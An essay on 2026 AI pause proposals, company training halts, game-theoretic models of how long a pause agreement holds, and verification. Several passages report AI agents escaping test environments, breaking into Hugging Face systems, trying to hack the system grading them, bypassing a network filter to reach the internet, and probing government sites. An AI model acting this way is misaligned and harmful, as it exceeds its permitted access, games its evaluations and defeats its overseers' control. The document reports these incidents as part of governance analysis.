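Press coverage did not distinguish preparing to slow down from slowing down. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) said the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. In 2023, some supporters of conditional pauses had warned that a public campaign would turn any careful proposal into a simple demand to stop, and that companies would respond by doing whatever looked safe to the public. The coverage bears out the first half of that prediction. It may also have helped the signatories, since a call for a slowdown attracts more attention than a request for governance tools.

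### Why Amodei changed his mind

Later evidence persuaded Amodei, for example. He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time couldn't deceive people, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models offer researchers almost endless insight.

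Two developments changed Amodei's view about slowing down now. AI was accelerating AI research, and OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. He describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar motives could have been catastrophic.

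The incident weakens one argument against late pauses, that clear evidence will arrive only with a disaster. This failure came early enough to learn from, before anyone had built the Automated Coder. It is weaker evidence that the next failure will be as mild. Because it happened in a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, opponents of a slowdown could also blame OpenAI's test setup rather than AI in general.

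Amodei proposes slowing progress in three steps rather than halting it. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would require government support because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Without that support, companies may be unable to agree to slow down even if they all want to.

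### Replies to Amodei

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, two of Anthropic's main competitors, reacted favourably to the proposal, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

Karpf himself was much more critical. He believes Amodei is sincere but puts commercial ambition first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Whether a company accepts a rule that would make it lose customers or its lead is a better test of this criticism than what it says. Letting in evaluators does not make it lose either.

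More specifically, Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are backed by a government that can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites can't force it to do anything. If they earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn, many will eventually apply for jobs there.

Two months later OpenAI started a similar scheme with four outside groups, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. They address some of Karpf's worries about the revolving door, but not his main one, because OpenAI can still end the arrangement. For a conditional pause, evaluators would need the power to report a crossed threshold to someone who can order a stop.

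### What happened when companies stopped

OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run. These cases are better evidence that the companies are willing to pause than any statement, because the companies gave something up by stopping.

| | OpenAI, summer | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face incident and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a new model | An agent in training got onto the internet | More time for security and alignment |
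| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days at most | At least six weeks |

In the summer, OpenAI acted on evidence that was far from conclusive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security requirements, and estimated that monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors.

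The framework worked partly as a conditional commitment should. OpenAI had set a threshold in advance, and it showed real restraint when there was possible evidence of crossing it. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. It had good reasons, since most of the document dated from 2023 and dealt with dangers that were then theoretical. Still, a commitment isn't very firm if the company can rewrite the conditions when they start to bind.

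Anthropic reached a different conclusion that month, saying its most capable models didn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios noted. Both decisions could be right, because the companies had different models and controls. But the contrast shows that serious incidents don't by themselves lead companies to agree to stop.

The September halt followed a more specific failure. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed this couldn't happen in its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe. The company stopped that run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026). OpenAI promised not to resume until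 it had closed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps.

This was a small conditional pause, triggered by a failed assumption, and OpenAI had to pass a test before restarting. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI's own testing agents also found new paths to the internet. Passing the restart test therefore didn't mean that the systems were secure, and outside evaluators had a reason to keep looking for vulnerabilities after the pause ended.

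While the halt was still in force, OpenAI proposed generalizing the arrangement in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration for now. Such a requirement would shift the political burden from critics, who usually have to justify a stop, to developers, who would have to justify continuing.

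Unusually, no specific incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company moved the run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, though this probably delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

These cases show that companies will stop for days or weeks to fix a problem they can identify. They are weaker evidence of whether a company would stop for a year to do open-ended safety research. OpenAI's two halts lasted less than a month in total, and both had an end that the company could work towards. Nobody knows in advance when alignment research will be good enough, so a long pause would be much harder to defend to investors.

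Continuing without a pause can also harm a company. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the summer pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. If skilled employees refuse to work for a reckless company, a brief pause may be in its commercial interest. Freedman still expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts last.

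OpenAI said it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). So far the first pause does not seem to have discredited the second, which gives some support to the view that pausing builds a habit. The evidence is limited because both pauses were short and each followed a visible failure. A long pause with no visible trigger would be a harder test.

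### Whether governments would enforce a pause

Companies willing to pause still need a government to hold their competitors to the same rules, and in September the US government would not do so. President Trump agreed with President Xi of China to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. But he thought the fears were overblown and, as Condon reported, told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

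Trump's reason was that America has a large lead over China and should keep it. In Gan's model, a large lead is what makes a pause feasible. But a politician who puts protecting the lead above all else will never find a good time to pause, because pausing gives up an advantage when the lead is large and risks defeat when it is small.

Companies may still change the politics by asking for rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported pacing through joint action by AI companies and government measures that change their incentives. It promised specific proposals later, after its policies on cybersecurity. That order is understandable, since governments can already see the damage from cyberattacks, but it postpones the question of pacing, which would require greater sacrifices.

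In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30), OpenAI called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted on the need to keep building smarter AI. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Such limits are easier to support now than a limit on next year's models, because they restrict something nobody has built yet. If OpenAI means what the AI Futures Project means by superintelligence, however, the limits would apply only after the takeoff period, by which time developers would already have trained all the models that make takeoff dangerous in Gan's scenario.

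## How long an agreement to pause can hold

A country that pauses alone runs out of time when its rival catches up. If both countries pause, neither loses ground, so the delay can last much longer. In Gan's scenario, a twelve-month pause by both countries lowers the global risk of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent after a pause by the front-runner alone. But a joint pause of 24 months leaves a risk of 7 percent, and one of 36 months leaves 2.3 percent. (If the rival's danger continues until it has finished takeoff too, the 24-month pause leaves 79 percent.)

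These figures assume that nobody cheats. Each country would gain from cheating, so the agreement lasts only while each can detect the other's cheating and respond in time.

### The agreement game

Gan models a pause agreement as a game between the governments of the front-runner and its rival. The front-runner proposes a level of monitoring, and the rival accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If monitors catch one country advancing in time, the other can resume the race by restarting its own research.

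The numbers in Gan's model are assumptions that aren't based on evidence. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Value |
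|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and gets away with it | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Each country's threat to restart is believable because, if it discovers the other cheating, its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

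Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries will pay for it. Let B, C and R be the values of a successful breakout, cooperation and a race. L is the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still helps. If monitors would find a secret programme at an average rate of f times a month, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−fL). Cheating doesn't pay as long as f is at least ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/L. If monitoring costs each country kf, both will accept it only if kf is no more than C − R, their gain from cooperating. An agreement is therefore possible only if

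ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / L ≤ (C − R) / k.

With Gan's values, the logarithm is 0.383, the gain is 1.5 and k is 27. The window must then be at least 6.89 months.

Deterring cheating in this sense takes little monitoring. With a twelve-month window, monitors need only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time, because a country that gets caught loses so much. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of success. Cutting that to 10 percent would take enough monitoring to produce about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. A government that doubts its rival would weigh the risks of cheating this carefully would find the agreement much too weak.

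### Why time works against the agreement

The front-runner's window to respond to a cheating rival is the rival's catch-up time, minus any time the front-runner needs to restart. The catch-up time is 12 months when the pause begins. During the pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner.

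| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of monitoring | Gain left after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The catch-up time passes 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but the burden of doing so would outweigh the benefits of cooperation. Observers would get no warning of this from the front-runner's visible lead, since it hasn't changed.

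The next table shows how the date moves when one input changes.

| Change | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never possible |
| The front-runner needs a month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
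| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| The front-runner would win 55% of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| The rival has equal compute but is six months behind | 6.9 | Never possible |

(Month 31.8 is where the game stops applying. By then less of the planned 36-month pause remains than a cheat would need to catch up.)

Matched safety research helps an agreement hold by making cooperation safer. In the simulation, it lowers the risk after a 36-month joint pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6 and makes cheating less tempting. The benefit remains unless checking the research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also describes joint safety research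 as a promising place to start, arguing that because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, such research might succeed even if other kinds of agreement fail.

An agreement between equal rivals can't hold for as long, because neither has a lead for the other to erase. A rival with the front-runner's compute that starts six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half the usual amount, an agreement between these two could at least begin. If the countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead immediately, and how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead the cheater needs to dominate the other. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at Gan's monitoring cost. If it takes twelve, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

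### What the dates depend on

Month 18.9 is an example, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The fall in catch-up time comes from Gan's model of the rival, but the 6.89-month limit comes from invented payoffs. Gan also keeps those payoffs fixed throughout the pause, although governments' views of the danger and the prize would surely change.

When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of the simulation, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the front-runner would rather let a cheat go ahead than join the race. Its threat to restart isn't believable until 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the agreement holds only from then until month 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the threat is believable at once, but cooperation is worth so little more than racing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

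Gan also treats it as a strategic defeat if a rival overtakes the front-runner at the frozen frontier. In the simulation, a front-runner that ignored the cheating and waited out all 36 months would still reach top-expert-dominating AI first, because the rival's own research is slow. A secret advance is therefore worth deterring only if a country can exploit a temporary lead before takeoff ends.

### Whether greater danger makes countries cooperate

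Other models of AI races disagree about how countries respond to danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that fear can make a moratorium serve each country's own interest. In its model, two countries choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which is safe but makes winning less likely. One case is a winner-takes-all contest between two equal countries, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty the paper plots. By the paper's equations, a joint pause is stable in this case once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. Between those values, both a joint pause and a race are stable, so the outcome depends on trust.

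Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about a race already under way. A catastrophe would harm both countries whichever of them caused it, so each country would suffer the same harm from it whether it deployed first or second. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter either country from deploying first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is even more pessimistic, because it models countries that care only about relative capability, and any unilateral pause makes the country that pauses less secure.

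How long a pause can hold depends mainly on whether a country makes the world safer by holding back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues it does, because a country that pauses may still win, and win safely. In Tan's model, the rival will deploy anyway, so holding back mostly means losing. Tan's assumption fits the last months of takeoff better than the time before the Automated Coder, which is a reason to negotiate early. Tan also expects verification to become unstable in the final "breakout" stage and recommends sharing the winner's gains so that countries fear coming second less.

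### Verifying a pause

Gan's model includes an average rate at which monitors find a secret programme, but not how they find it. Most monitoring proposals start with chips, because large AI projects need many of them and inspectors can count them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things that people can check now or soon, including how much compute a country has, where that compute is, and how much of it is used for training rather than running models.

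MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how verification might work between countries that don't trust each other. Devices on a data centre's network record what passes through, and the operator commits to those records in advance. Inspectors then pick records at random and check them in isolated facilities, for example by running the same computation again. This could let them tell training from ordinary use without checking every record.

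Preparation would make an agreement to pause much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project warns that without it, countries might temporarily have to shut down most of their AI chips to prove they had paused. Smuggling is also a problem because, as Kokotajlo points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, China can't prove it is complying if its government doesn't know where the chips smuggled into the country are.

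According to the summary of that interview, the first verification hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. In Gan's example, monitoring uses up more than half of each country's gain from the start. If the lower estimates are right, the expense of monitoring would probably not end the agreement. But neither figure accounts for the secrets a country might reveal to inspectors, a risk that has made arms control rare.

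### Applying the test to Plan A

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at top-expert-dominating AI, and restart in 2040. In Gan's scenario, that is the most dangerous capability level to pause at, but approaching it slowly gives researchers six years to prepare. At Gan's fitted safety yield, and if all the knowledge they gain stays useful, the state hazard at the start of the pause would be about 0.006 a month, compared with about 0.6 at the end of a full-speed takeoff.

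A five-year pause is far longer than Gan's example can support. If the pause began in January 2035, the agreement would stop being worthwhile in the summer of 2036. Matched safety research would extend it to early 2037, and Gan's equations imply that halving the price of monitoring would extend it to early 2038.

However, Plan A assumes that compute will be growing much more slowly by then. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the stock of compute grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, which at the midpoint means doubling about every 18 months instead of every six. If the rival's catch-up time still started at 12 months, a rough calculation with Gan's model suggests the agreement would last about four years, or the full five with matched safety research.

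But Plan A also makes the two countries more equal, because it makes all AI research public and raises China's compute from about a tenth of America's to more than half. If the countries were equal and a twelve-month lead were decisive, the same slower growth would let the agreement hold for only about two and a half years.

All these dates assume that a cheater can use its normal research compute, which Plan A's inspectors are supposed to prevent. Both countries would trace existing chips through sales records, control the few factories that make new ones, and move nearly all of them to audited sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that these measures would account for 98.5 percent of chips. Research on the remaining 1.5 percent would be about an eighth as fast, by Gan's square-root rule. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would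 need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Some people think a small hidden project could take much less time to build the AI that an agreement is meant to delay. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, the large projects could build it in a few months, which would make having no agreement even more dangerous. This is a good reason to attempt a deal, but it doesn't make a five-year deal any safer.

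The length of a pause may also be limited by how long political agreements last. The START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before New START lapsed in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Astral Codex Ten's account. Plan A is meant to finish within about a decade partly for this reason.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Inspectors can limit secret projects, but they can't stop a government from expelling them and using its audited data centres to race. By then the compute overhang could be enormous. Forethought calculates that compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take about two weeks in 2033 and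 less than a day in 2040.

Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. As a backup, the United States would build its new data centres somewhere like Mongolia and China would build its own somewhere like Canada, where the other side could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. If the deal collapsed, both countries would return to roughly the compute they had before it. This would remove the overhang, and a country planning to cheat would know it could lose the chips it needed.

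The threat to destroy a cheat's data centres has to be believable, like the threat to restart in Gan's game. Forethought doubts that it would be. A country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own, and both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the cheat from rebuilding. By the late 2030s that could be most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would here prevent the punishment. The punishment could also come too late if detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres took several days.

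Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres to enforce a pause would have huge downsides, and he thinks it should, so that no government does it over a trade dispute. He expects a government to do it anyway if it believes it is about to lose everything. He concedes that if the danger looked only moderate, the other countries might back down and let the country that broke the agreement proceed. Even then, he thinks the years of slower progress would have left the world better off.

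This reply is convincing for a blatant attempt at domination but less so for an ambiguous one, such as a company that claims to have solved alignment and persuades its own government. Sabotage without an agreement has a similar weakness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage keep AI progress slow only while countries can see and disrupt each other's projects.

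### Limiting chips as well

An agreement could avoid much of this problem by also stopping the production of AI chips. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, the rival's catch-up time in Gan's model would no longer fall, and the agreement could hold for as long as the payoffs stayed the same. If the agreement did collapse, that would also be less dangerous, because countries would need years to build the missing data centres. New ideas could still shorten the response window, since researchers can find many of them with little compute.

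Forethought proposes a version of the pause in which countries ban new chip factories and data centres but let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers Plan A's approach. Nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm, and he suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. Plentiful compute would also let developers use designs that are safer but much less efficient. Forethought acknowledges that better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

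Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but it would start by limiting chips because this is easier to reverse. Countries could build more data centres later if they came to trust their inspectors, but they would be very reluctant to tear down ones they had already built.
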